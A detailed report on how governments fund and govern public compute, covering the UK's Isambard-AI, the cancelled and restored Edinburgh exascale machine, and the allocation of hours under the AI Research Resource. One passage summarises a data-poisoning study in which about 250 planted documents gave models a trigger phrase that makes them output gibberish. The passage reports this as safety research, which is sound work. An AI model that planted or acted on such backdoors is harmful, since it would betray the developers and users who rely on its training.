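# Public funding and governance of compute and data-centre programmes

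## What public compute programmes are and how governments pay for them

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or has the right to allocate. Compute means the processing power used to train and run AI models or scientific simulations, and also the machines that supply it. Governments were buying compute long before AI became an industry. American defence agencies paid for much of the first generation of supercomputers, and later national facilities in the United States and Europe served climate scientists, nuclear weapons laboratories and university researchers.

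Training a large AI model now takes more computing power than nearly any university or small company can afford, and governments have responded with new public compute programmes. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts and found governments worried about falling behind other countries, about depending on a few American firms, and about research that companies have little reason to fund, including AI safety. Many governments also help private data centres with land, permits and tax relief. This support is not strictly public compute, because the government usually gets no computing time in return, but it tends to be part of the same plans. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covers both.

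### The machines and their units

An AI supercomputer is a large number of GPUs connected so that they can work on one problem together. GPUs were first made for video game graphics, but they suit AI because they do many calculations at once, and the term now commonly covers AI chips of any make. The GPUs sit in servers, the servers sit in cabinets, and a fast network links them. A storage system supplies the data and saves copies of the model during training. The data centre consists of the building, transformers, cooling plant and physical security around these machines. Many data centres contain no AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as an AI supercomputer only if it is on a single campus, uses chips suited to AI training, and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time it opens.

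Three units come up often. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour. Governments grant computing time in GPU-hours, and companies sell it in the same unit. An AI exaFLOPS is a speed of a quintillion (a 1 with 18 zeros) calculations per second, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI tolerates. Megawatts measure electrical power, which matters to grid operators and planning officers.

Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol, shows how exaFLOPS, megawatts and GPU-hours relate. Its builders, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024), report in *Isambard-AI* that it has 5,448 GPUs, which together deliver about 21 AI exaFLOPS and draw just under 5 megawatts. Running every GPU all year would provide 47.7 million GPU-hours. So 1,000 GPUs of that generation deliver roughly 3.9 AI exaFLOPS, draw about 0.9 megawatts and provide up to 8.8 million GPU-hours a year. These ratios change over time because newer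 chips do more work per hour and per watt.

AI exaFLOPS measure a computer's speed in lower-precision arithmetic. Isambard-AI reaches 21 AI exaFLOPS, but only about 0.25 exaFLOPS in the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations usually need, which is far more precise and far slower. When a government promises an "exascale" computer for scientists, it normally means exascale at 64-bit precision.

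### Six ways to pay

The oldest method is to buy and own the machine. Isambard-AI cost over £200 million for the hardware and its prefabricated data centre, and over £300 million including electricity and staff for an expected five to six years. At full use over five years, this total comes to about £1.26 per GPU-hour. If half the hours go unused, each used hour costs twice as much, and the owner cannot pass the extra cost on. This is why utilisation, the share of a machine's available time that people use, gets so much attention.

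Under an advance purchase, the government agrees to buy part of a centre's computing time before the centre is built, and private companies then build and run it. Lenders prefer projects that already have a customer, so a modest public contract can bring in a larger private investment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allows the EU to commit to buying time worth up to 17% of the cost of a large AI centre's computing equipment, for at least five years. The countries taking part must at least match that sum, and the companies cover the rest and all running costs.

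A government can instead subsidise each hour used. It pays part of the price when an eligible researcher or start-up rents a privately owned GPU, as India does, or hands out vouchers for commercial cloud services. This is quick to start and easy to stop. Davies and Vipra object that the money may simply subsidise companies that already dominate the market, and that it leaves the country as dependent on them as before.

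A government can also take a share in a company that builds and runs the centre, as South Korea originally planned for its national centre. Or it can lend, directly or through a public bank, though lending has played a small part so far. Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* reports that the European Investment Bank has offered European projects advice and possible co-financing. Finally, a government can give land, faster permits, grid connections or tax relief, none of which shows up as spending the way a purchase does.

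The methods differ most in who loses money when things go wrong. Contracts can shift the burden, but it usually falls like this:

| Way to pay | If the machine is late | If it stands idle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own the machine | Government, less any penalty the supplier owes | Government |
| Buy time in advance | The builder, unless government has prepaid | Government for the hours it reserved; the builder for the rest |
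| Subsidise each hour used | The provider | The provider; the subsidy stays unspent |
| Take a share in a company | All shareholders, government included, up to what they put in | The same shareholders |
| Lend | The borrower, and the lender too if the borrower defaults | The same |
| Give land, permits or tax relief | The company, while the public goes without the land and grid capacity | The company, while government misses the jobs and tax it expected |

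In practice, governments mix these approaches. The UK plan, for instance, keeps publicly controlled supercomputers for training large models and adds rented cloud capacity for lighter or more irregular work.

Governments can attach conditions to any of the six. Safety conditions address the risks of AI models that people build or run with the help of public money, land or computing time. Security conditions cover protecting chips, data or model files from theft or misuse. A centre could meet every security condition and still host the training of a dangerous model. Davies and Vipra found that most governments were exploring conditions on use, and that the most common ones concerned open publication and licences.

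How much a government can enforce depends heavily on how it paid. A government that owns a computing system decides who uses it. One that buys a sixth of the system's hours controls those hours, plus whatever else it wrote into the contract. One that gave only tax relief must rely on the terms of the relief and on general law.

### From announcement to replacement

A programme starts when a minister announces a sum and often a date. The sum then has to enter an approved budget. Next, companies or universities bid in a tender, which is followed by a contract, construction, several years of operation, and replacement.

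Compute programmes vary widely in how long they take to get running. In Bristol, the government sounded out possible hosts in July 2023 and announced the award on 13 September, and the university signed with a supplier in mid-October. A first batch of 168 GPUs was running on 26 March 2024. The whole machine was due in service within 12 months of signature, though DSIT was still describing an early-access scheme in the first half of 2025. The university could move quickly largely because it already had a site with 5 megawatts of power and its team was already buying another supercomputer. The EU's large AI centres, the "gigafactories", are taking longer. The European Commission dates the first announcement to February 2025, the enabling law to January 2026 and the start of construction to 2027. The EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, opened its *Call for tenders for the selection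 of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) on 30 July 2026. After an extension, the deadlines are 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027.

If a government cancels a programme before signing the contract, the treasury loses little more than staff time and some credibility. Others may lose more, since bidders have paid to prepare their bids and a host university may have started on the building. Such losses are part of why the UK's cancellation at Edinburgh in 2024 caused such anger. A tender can also fail because no acceptable bidder comes forward.

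Once a government signs the contract, it owes money to a supplier that has ordered chips, and the cost of cancelling rises quickly. The worst time to cancel is probably when the centre is half built, because the government has spent much of the money and nobody has used the centre. Closing a finished machine saves little. For example, on the Bristol figures, about two thirds of the lifetime cost has been spent by opening day, so even closing it immediately would save only the remaining third.

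One way to soften this is staged release, in which capacity grows in steps and each step opens only when the operator has met set requirements. This creates several cheaper stopping points instead of one expensive one. Bristol built in phases but did not use staged release, because nothing had to be proved before the second phase could open.

During operation, the main question is allocation, meaning the rules and decisions by which users get computing time. At this stage, whoever controls the machine can also order a halt, which stops work on it for one user or for everyone. A halt costs much less than a closure. Dividing Isambard-AI's £300 million by its expected life gives about £140,000 to £165,000 a day, which is roughly what a full day's halt would waste, less the electricity saved. A moratorium, by contrast, temporarily stops approvals of new data centres and does not affect running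 machines.

Supercomputers are due for replacement after about five years, when the hardware may still work but newer machines are much faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, a machine that led the world when it opened would have about 1% of the leading machine's performance five years later. Governments have often budgeted for buying a machine but not for replacing it. In July 2025 DSIT warned of a "cliff-edge", with most of the UK's public research systems due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

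### Announced money and firm money

Announced funding is money that a government has promised but not yet put in an approved budget. Firm funding is in an approved budget, and officials can commit it through contracts. Press coverage rarely separates the two, though the amounts can differ greatly.

The EU's AI gigafactories, for example, have a headline figure of €30 billion. According to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), up to €10 billion of this is EU and national money, and at least €20 billion is private investment that the organisers hope to attract. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) put the firm part of the EU's contribution at around €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. Any further EU money depends on the EU's next long-term budget. Even counting the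 matching funds in full, the firm public money is therefore about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the headline figure.

None of this makes the announcement false, and governments announce early partly because companies need time to find partners and sites. But to interpret a large figure, a reader needs to know whether it includes private money, how many years it covers, and whether any parliament or council has voted for it. Figures described as "up to" an amount need particular caution because they set a maximum but no minimum. Committed money can also expire. For example, countries that wanted to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund for these centres had to transfer the money by 31 August 2026, while the tender was still open.

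### How small the public share is

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments between them in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They spent over $210 billion of that between July and September, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, the €10 billion of public money in the gigafactory plan equals around five days of the four companies' spending, and the UK's "up to £2 billion" for public compute through 2030 equals a little more than one. The companies' figures also cover warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and they build worldwide, so the comparison is slightly unfair. But most of the money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and even if the companies' total were halved, the public money for gigafactories would equal only around ten days of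 their spending.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Their data cover only 10–20% of the world's capacity and probably miss more private machines than public ones, so the true public share is likely even lower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimates that five American companies (the four above and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The largest machine that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips, about 37 times as many as Isambard-AI.

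Public machines still matter a great deal to university groups that would otherwise have no GPUs. Public ownership is a more limited way to govern AI, because rules that apply only to publicly owned machines don't cover most of the world's AI computing. Governments can influence more of it through land, permits and grid connections, but they then have to bargain with companies that can often build elsewhere.

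## Edinburgh's national supercomputer: cancelled in 2024, restored in 2025

The UK normally pays for one national supercomputer at a time, which scientists from many fields share. Since 2021 this has been ARCHER2 at the University of Edinburgh, which DSIT funded through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that distributes most public research money. ARCHER2 is used mainly for simulation, not AI. Materials science took 42% of its time, fluid dynamics 17% and climate science 10%, according to *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation that UKRI commissioned from the consultancy London Economics.

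ARCHER2 runs at 19.5 petaflops (19.5 quadrillion calculations per second) and ranked 22nd in the world when it opened in November 2021. It had since fallen to 88th, according to *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Before ARCHER2 opened, UKRI already believed that some scientific questions needed an exascale machine, which runs at 1,000 petaflops, about 50 times as fast as ARCHER2. UKRI and the business department of the day commissioned a business case for one but did not approve it. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 also identified the need, and the second recommended starting work immediately and reaching exascale by 2026.

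### From the announcement to the steel frame

In October 2023 DSIT, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, announced an £800 million exascale computer at Edinburgh. The government also promised £500 million for AI computing. The university spent £31 million on a building for the new machine.

Labour won the election in July 2024, and its decision to shelve both projects became public in August. A DSIT spokesperson blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". Times Higher Education quoted John Womersley, a former research council head who was advising the university. He called the decision a surprise but also said that people in Edinburgh had known the project "wasn't nailed down".

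Ten months later the government reversed its decision. In the June 2025 spending review the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave Edinburgh up to £750 million, as EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, reported in *University set to host £750m National Supercomputer* (2025). Days earlier, the government had restored funding for AI computing as part of a larger expansion of the separate AI Research Resource.

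Construction started in June 2026. UKRI will own the machine and the university will host it, according to LBC's *Construction work starts on £750m national supercomputer*. By September the steel frame was complete and a minister had signed the last beam (EPCC, *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build*, 2026). The tender for the computer opened only at the end of July, so the building is going up before the machine has been chosen. EPCC (2026) expects to learn the winner in early 2027 and service to begin in the first quarter of 2028.

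DSIT, which cancelled the project and then restored it, has since closed, but the project continues. In August 2026, MPs complained that important issues were going unaddressed after the closure (Times Higher Education, *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026).

### Was there ever any money?

The two main parties have never settled their dispute over the funding. In *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, Salmon (2026) wrote of "protracted arguments" between them.

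Peter Kyle, the science secretary at the time of the cancellation, defended it to a House of Lords committee in November 2024. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) quotes him as saying "I did not cut anything, because the programme did not exist". He said nobody had been able to show him a DSIT document confirming the funding. He faced a £1.3 billion shortfall, which matches the sum of the £800 million and the £500 million. He said he could have cut other parts of his budget, carried on as if the money were there, or asked the Treasury for money it did not have.

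Conservative Party members have repeatedly disputed the claim that their government never budgeted for the machine, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*.

The evidence favours Kyle on the narrow question of whether an approved budget contained the money. The National Audit Office found that DSIT and its predecessors did not fund the big step up in computing power until 2025. The timing of spending reviews also supports him. British departments get most of their firm funding one spending review at a time, and the review in force in October 2023 ran only to March 2025. Much of the bill for a machine due in 2026, including all its running costs, would have come after that date. The Treasury can commit money further ahead but rarely does, and in March 2026 only two DSIT programmes had budgets running past the current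 review period.

Kyle's wider claim, that there was no programme at all, is harder to accept. The auditors wrote that DSIT and UKRI had developed a proposal for an exascale system, and attributed its cancellation to "short-term affordability challenges". Sir Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, gave MPs a similar account in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), saying that UKRI had written a business case for a new national service but there was not enough "fiscal headroom" when it came forward. A business case normally includes costs, so Kyle's description of the project as "uncosted" looks too strong.

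The missing budget line did not force the cancellation either. In the Budget of October 2024, less than three months later, the Chancellor raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5% in real terms, a figure Kyle gave in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). The government had ring-fenced some of the new money for Horizon Europe, the EU research programme, but it had some choice about how to spend the rest. The fairest account is probably that the Conservatives announced a real project without securing the money for it, and that Labour had other priorities until June 2025.

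### What came back

The funding restored in 2025 is £50 million less than the sum cancelled in 2024. It covers construction, five years of operation and a contingency reserve. It is a firmer commitment than the earlier one because it came through a spending review.

The promised performance is less certain. In March 2026 the National Audit Office said that the machine would reach exascale only "in the best-case scenario". When construction began in June, ITPro's *Construction of 'world-changing' national supercomputer begins at Edinburgh University* reported that it would reach at least exascale. That month Chapman told MPs that he could not give its world ranking until UKRI had bought the hardware, and promised only a place in the top 50, a lower ranking than ARCHER2 had when it launched. Until the tender determines the machine's performance, "50 times ARCHER2" is best read as a target.

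The design will rely on GPUs, like the large machines the EU is deploying. ARCHER2 runs on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, is disappointed that the UK did not move faster, but he points out that scientists have adapted many common programs to GPUs since 2020.

EPCC is also helping to buy a national machine for the first time, and Parsons chairs the group making the purchase. He hopes EPCC's involvement will shorten the awkward period between installation and normal service. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its advanced hardware and new software needed far more testing than expected. On the original schedule, it would have ranked 13th in the world.

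The site's 30-megawatt grid connection survived the cancellation and may have saved the project from a much longer delay. The university had paid for it earlier, and EPCC dates it to 2020, well before the exascale announcement. A new connection can take several years, and the auditors concluded that the machine could not be switched on in 2027 without the existing one. The supercomputer will be able to use 24 of the 30 megawatts in the extended computer room.

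### What the "£8 per £1" measures

Supporters of the new machine often cite ARCHER2's economic return. ITPro, for example, reported that it "has generated £8 per £1 invested". The figure comes from Herr's evaluation, which puts benefits at £4.27 billion and public costs at £511.5 million, a ratio of 8.3. Both totals include projections up to ARCHER2's planned closure on 21 November 2026.

Of that cost, £99.6 million is for the computer and £411.9 million is grants to the researchers who used it. A government that spends £1 on a supercomputer without also funding the research should therefore not expect £8 back.

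The benefits also come mostly from research funding. Some 87%, or £3.7 billion, are spillovers, meaning gains to the wider economy when businesses build on publicly funded science. Such gains are very hard to trace to a particular machine, so the evaluators instead took a general estimate of the return on public research, converted it into a multiplier of £4.6 per £1, and applied it to the share of the research that depended on ARCHER2. That share, 65%, was the median answer in a survey of ARCHER2's users, who have an interest in keeping a national supercomputer.

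The overall return of £8.3 depends heavily on the choice of multiplier. A 2019 evaluation by the same firm used £12.7, which would raise the return to about £21 if the spillovers rose in proportion. The evaluators' own low value, £1.4, would reduce it to about £3.3. Their simulations gave a 90% range of £4.6 to £24.1.

A more basic problem is that, without ARCHER2, the research councils would probably have given much of the grant money to other scientists, whose work would also have had spillovers. Herr makes a version of this point in a footnote to explain why a second, narrower estimate leaves out most of the value of publications. That estimate also leaves out the spillovers and the grants. It compares the remaining £517 million of benefits with the £99.6 million spent on the machine, which gives £5.2 per £1.

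This is a better measure of what the computer itself contributed. The largest items are £189 million that researchers would otherwise have spent on commercial cloud services and £154 million from the higher earnings of people who trained on the machine, plus the tax on those earnings. The earnings figure rests partly on users' own reports, so even £5.2 is a rough estimate, with a 90% range of £2.2 to £18.4. Evaluations of other supercomputing centres vary even more, from £0.92 per £1 at a British centre in its early years to €37 per €1 in Finland. ARCHER2 was probably worth more than it cost, but the evidence does not support planning a budget around a return of £8 per £1.

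### What the delay cost

A government that delays buying a supercomputer can get a faster one for the same money, but users go without a new machine in the meantime.

Comparing the new machine with ARCHER2 gives an estimate of how fast computing gets cheaper. The National Audit Office expects the new machine to cost about 10 times as much to build and maintain, and to be at most about 50 times as powerful. That would be five times the power per pound over the six years between the two opening dates, a gain of about 30% a year. If the new machine reaches only 600 petaflops, the gain is about 20% a year.

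If an on-time machine ran for five years, a machine two years late would run for only three of them, but it would be 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69 times as fast. It would do 3 × 1.69 ≈ 5.1 years' worth of the on-time machine's work, compared with 5, so by this measure the delay would not reduce the total work done.

But benefit does not always rise in proportion to computing capacity. Herr's evaluation also estimated that ARCHER2, with five times its predecessor's capacity, produced only 2.5 to 2.9 times the benefit the older machine would have produced had it kept running. At a similar rate, a machine that is 30% faster produces about 17% more benefit, so three years of the late machine are worth about 4.1 years of the on-time one.

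The table expresses this in pounds by applying ARCHER2's return to a £750 million machine, assuming that a computer costing far more than ARCHER2 would earn as much per pound. The ten-month row is the time between cancellation and restoration, and the two-year row is roughly the gap between the 2023 review's target and the current opening date.

| Delay | Computing done, in years of the on-time machine | Benefit, in the same units | Loss at £5.2 per £1 | Loss at £8.3 per £1 |
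| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | – | – |
| Ten months | 5.2 | 4.75 | £190 million | £310 million |
| Two years | 5.1 | 4.1 | £690 million | £1.1 billion |

The last column uses the £8 figure as the press does and is probably too high. Even the £5.2 column overstates the loss, because ARCHER2 kept running during the ten months and produced perhaps £75 million of benefit, calculated the same way. That leaves a net loss of about £115 million.

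The table could also be too optimistic, because it assumes the delay led to a faster machine. So far there is little sign of that at Edinburgh. The 2023 plan was for an exascale machine at £800 million, and the current plan is for exascale at best, at £750 million. The £800 million figure never went through a completed tender, so it may have been unrealistic, and the two budgets may not cover the same things. But if the delay brought no extra speed, the ten months cost £650 million at £5.2 per £1, before counting ARCHER2's contribution.

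By putting off £750 million of spending for ten months, the government gained about £21 million at the Treasury's standard discount rate of 3.5%. On the table's assumptions, with ARCHER2 still running, the delay was a net loss if the new machine brings more than about 90p of benefit per £1. The case against the delay therefore does not depend on the £8 figure, or even the £5.2 one. The best defence of the decision is that the Treasury was short of cash that year and that other research would have suffered if DSIT had found the money internally. This has some force, since most of the return credited to ARCHER2 is a return on research in general.

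The cancellation explains only part of the two-year delay. After the government restored the funding in June 2025, UKRI took another 13 months to open the tender. The auditors blamed both DSIT and UKRI for acting too slowly to replace ARCHER2, and traced the problem to reviews that the government had left unanswered since 2021.

This is now affecting users. UKRI planned to close ARCHER2 more than a year before its replacement opens, a decision Parsons called inexplicable. To fill the gap, UKRI is spending £76 million on four smaller machines at Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London, according to Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers*. Edinburgh's share is £19.5 million to expand the existing Cirrus computer, according to ITPro's *Four national compute resources launched for cutting-edge science and research*.

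Chapman told MPs that together these machines would provide more capacity than ARCHER2 and that there "should be no gap for the users". That may be true of total capacity, but two of the four machines use GPUs, and many ARCHER2 programs need substantial rewriting before they run well on GPUs. Herr found that some of the largest simulations cannot run on GPUs at all, and smaller machines may not have room for them either. In the evaluators' survey, 74% of the 201 respondents said that having no national machine would be catastrophic for their work. They were answering a hypothetical question about a complete and permanent loss, so their answers are weak evidence about the effects of a gap of a year or so with partial cover. Researchers with the largest simulations will probably have the hardest time until 2028.

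## The UK's AI Research Resource: who gets the computing time

The Edinburgh machine is mainly for simulation. The UK government's separate programme for AI, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gives researchers, companies and public bodies free time on public GPUs. It began with Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn, a much smaller supercomputer at the University of Cambridge. Labour dropped the previous government's plan for more AI computing in the 2024 cuts, then announced in January 2025 that it would expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. By then the government will have invested over £350 million in the two original systems, according to UKRI's call for applications, *AIRR compute opportunity*.

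The early results look good. Salmon reports that London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated ARCHER2, counted 414 projects from 43 universities and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". About two fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. People who get expensive computing time for free have little reason to rate it poorly, so the evaluators' findings on demand are probably more informative. They found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period they studied, but demand was starting to approach the limit.

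### From 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS

In its July 2025 roadmap, DSIT promised to raise AIRR's capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. It planned to spend about £250 million at the start and about £750 million from 2027, including more than £300 million in 2029.

The target of 420 AI exaFLOPS is tight but not unrealistic. Isambard-AI's hardware and building cost roughly £10 million per AI exaFLOPS. Spending £1 billion on the other 399 would allow £2.5 million for each, so the price would have to fall by three quarters in about five years. That means getting about 32% more capacity per pound each year, close to the 30% a year estimated above for the improvement from ARCHER2 to the new Edinburgh machine. This assumes that none of the £1 billion goes on electricity or staff. Because the price falls over time, buying close to the deadline is the cheapest way to reach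 420, but users get little extra capacity in the meantime.

By late 2026 little of the planned increase had arrived. In June Cambridge launched Zenith, a £36 million upgrade of Dawn that uses AMD chips and is roughly six times as fast, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI. DSIT's baseline of 21 AI exaFLOPS is about what Isambard-AI delivers, so Dawn contributed very little to it, and Zenith is probably much less powerful than Isambard-AI. The rented part of the plan has also started. The government's official guidance for the programme, *AI Research Resource* (2026), has included a call for cloud access since 17 July.

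The biggest addition is a £750 million AI supercomputer, announced by ministers in June 2026 and due to go live in 2030. It will mix several kinds of chip. DSIT had already provisionally set aside the same sum for expansion from 2027, so this is probably the same money under a new name. It is separate from the £750 million for Edinburgh. About £400 million of the new supercomputer's funding is for specialised chips, including £150 million that the government promises in advance to spend on new chips for inference (running a finished model rather than training one).

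The twentyfold increase therefore depends largely on one machine that is due to open in the same year as the deadline. Edinburgh's opening has slipped by about two years, and a similar delay to this machine would leave AIRR far below 420 in 2030. Meanwhile, the existing machines have dropped in the world ranking of supercomputers. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

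### How the government shares out the hours

Operators of shared supercomputers have traditionally tried to keep them full. A long queue of small jobs achieves this, and utilisation is easy to report to funders. DSIT argued in the roadmap that this approach had favoured throughput over impact, and that the application process was slow and hard to navigate. It promised to stop "simply filling machines" and to back large, ambitious projects that fit national priorities. Anyone may apply, but the government will not spread capacity thinly across projects.

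The new allocation model has three tracks. The general-use track gives academics, companies and public bodies access for short projects through a light application process. The mission-driven research track usually gives longer access, through calls on themes such as fusion or medical research. The third track guarantees capacity to two government bodies: the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies the risks of advanced AI models, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Each body decides how to use its share.

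Awards vary widely in size. The Gateway route, described in the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, is for first projects and other small ones. A themed call for science projects, reproduced in Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity*, offered up to a million GPU-hours. UKRI's AI Open Access call offers larger awards and is open to all sectors, but gives priority to six scientific areas.

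| Route | GPU-hours per project | Equivalent in GPUs running non-stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 within three months | Up to 5 |
| AI for Science call | 200,000 to 1 million over six months | 46 to 228 |
| AI Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or 12 months | 6 to 320 |
| Sovereign AI start-ups | Up to 1 million | Up to 114, if spread over a year |
| AI Security Institute | Set by the institute within its share | – |

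The largest award is about 6% of Isambard-AI for six months, which is a lot for a university group but too little to train a model close to the best commercial ones.

UKRI checks that each Open Access application is eligible, then sends it to other applicants, who each review up to five bids. Applicants who miss the review deadline are automatically rejected. Applicants cannot score anyone in their own ranking pool, so nobody gains by marking a competitor down. The scores sort the bids into three tiers. Top-tier bids get computing time first, with a partial lottery if there is not enough for all of them. Any remaining hours go to middle-tier bids, which may also be chosen by lottery. UKRI and the government department make the final decision, and winners get computing time but no cash.

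The guaranteed track is faster because it skips all this. When the Sovereign AI Unit opened its first call in June 2025, applicants had a week to answer 17 questions, and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Only university and public-sector researchers could apply to that call. By 2026 the unit was giving its computing hours mainly to start-ups.

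Reserved capacity can go unused, a problem the older approach avoided. If the government reserved a tenth of Isambard-AI and the holders used only half of it, about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year would go to waste, worth £3 million at the machine's full cost of £1.26 per GPU-hour. The operator can recover most of this by lending the spare hours to other users and taking them back when needed. UKRI's terms allow for this, as UKRI and DSIT may pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects and urgent national needs. They promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

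Accountability is a harder problem. University groups must at least persuade outside peer reviewers. The roadmap leaves AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit "maintaining accountability for how compute is used", but it doesn't state the size of their shares or require them to publish how they used them. AISI has a reasonable case for confidentiality because some of its work is sensitive. The case is weaker for start-ups, which receive a valuable subsidy that their competitors do not.

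### Sixty-seven million hours

The Sovereign AI Unit has grown into a £500 million fund that makes venture capital investments in companies and also gives them computing time. Each start-up can get up to a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The first to receive time included Prima Mente, which builds AI models of biology to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Cosine, which makes an AI coding assistant.

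In three months, the fund received over 200 applications from start-ups for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI could supply 47.7 million GPU-hours in a year (5,448 GPUs × 8,760 hours) if it never stopped for maintenance and had no other users. The start-ups therefore asked for 1.4 times its maximum annual supply, or nearly six times what it could supply in the three months in which they applied.

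The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours. A tenth of the machine's time would give start-ups 4.8 million hours a year, enough for 14 of the more than 200 applicants if each made an average-sized request. A fifth would be enough for 28. These shares are illustrative, because Sovereign AI announced that it was doubling the start-ups' hours without giving the figure before or after.

Requests for something free overstate what people need, and a fund's first call probably collects demand that had built up over a long time. Multiplying the 67 million hours requested by four would therefore not give a reliable figure for annual demand. At £1.26 an hour the requests were worth about £84 million, and the start-ups would surely have asked for less if they had had to pay even part of that. But the mismatch is so large that even cutting the requests by three quarters would not remove it, as they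 would still take up 35% of Isambard-AI for a year.

Doubling one group's hours on a machine of fixed size also takes hours from other users, unless the machine had some to spare. London Economics anticipated this, naming the Sovereign AI allocations as a main reason demand was approaching capacity. Zenith and the cloud service will help somewhat before 2030. After that, whether there is enough capacity will depend on how quickly demand grows, which nobody knows. In a forecast for the government, also reported by Salmon, the consultancy Technopolis projects that UK demand for AI compute will rise from 33–40 billion GPU-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031.

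These figures are hard to take literally. Even 33 billion GPU-hours a year would require 3.8 million GPUs running non-stop, which would draw about 3.4 gigawatts at Isambard-AI's efficiency. DSIT put the UK's entire data-centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts in 2025. Either British users get much of their AI computing from abroad, which is plausible, or the estimate is too high. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced compute. Isambard-AI's full output is around 0.1% of 33–40 billion hours, so the two estimates cannot be measuring the same thing. The 15% may partly reflect the study's survey, which Technopolis admits probably over-represents users of the national machines.

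### What the AI Security Institute has done with its share

DSIT expected AISI to use its share to test AI models, attack them to find weaknesses, and analyse the risks of the most advanced ones. Hazell reports that Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, described AISI's work on Isambard-AI at a London conference in June 2026, including a data-poisoning study with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Data poisoning means slipping harmful material into the text a model learns from.

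This is presumably the study that the three organisations published in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They added documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would become impractical as models grew. The result suggests that attacks get easier with scale, at least for this simple behaviour. Producing gibberish is mild sabotage, though, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so it remains unclear whether 250 documents could teach a leading model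 a dangerous behaviour.

The study is a good argument for the guaranteed track. AISI needs few GPUs of its own to test a company's finished model, because it can send the model questions. To learn how poisoning depends on model size, the researchers had to train dozens of models and control what went into each, which no company's public service would let them do.

Researchers outside government will soon have another source of compute. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised UK researchers $50 million worth of computing time a year for five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. At Isambard-AI's cost per hour, each year's donation would buy about 29 million GPU-hours, more than half the machine's annual output. NVIDIA has probably used commercial prices, though, which would mean fewer hours. Researchers will get the time through private cloud companies. The donation is generous,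 but it would leave a large part of British safety research dependent on a company that makes its money selling AI chips.

### What users have to accept

Ordinary users of Isambard-AI enter into a contract, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, when they first ask for access. The main safety, security and ethics terms are these:

- Users must obey UK law and government guidance on AI and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act. Bristol accepts no responsibility for checking that they do.
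- They must comply with UK and US export controls, the UK's National Security and Investment Act and its guidelines on research security. They may exchange data only with locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved.
- They may not do work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest level of UK government classification.
- They may not use the machine for illegal or "immoral" purposes, which include fraud, terrorism, pornography and incitement to racial hatred.
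- They may not use it commercially, and they must make their results freely available.

UKRI also considers ethics at the application stage, where one of the four criteria reviewers score is how a project will handle ethical and responsible-research questions.

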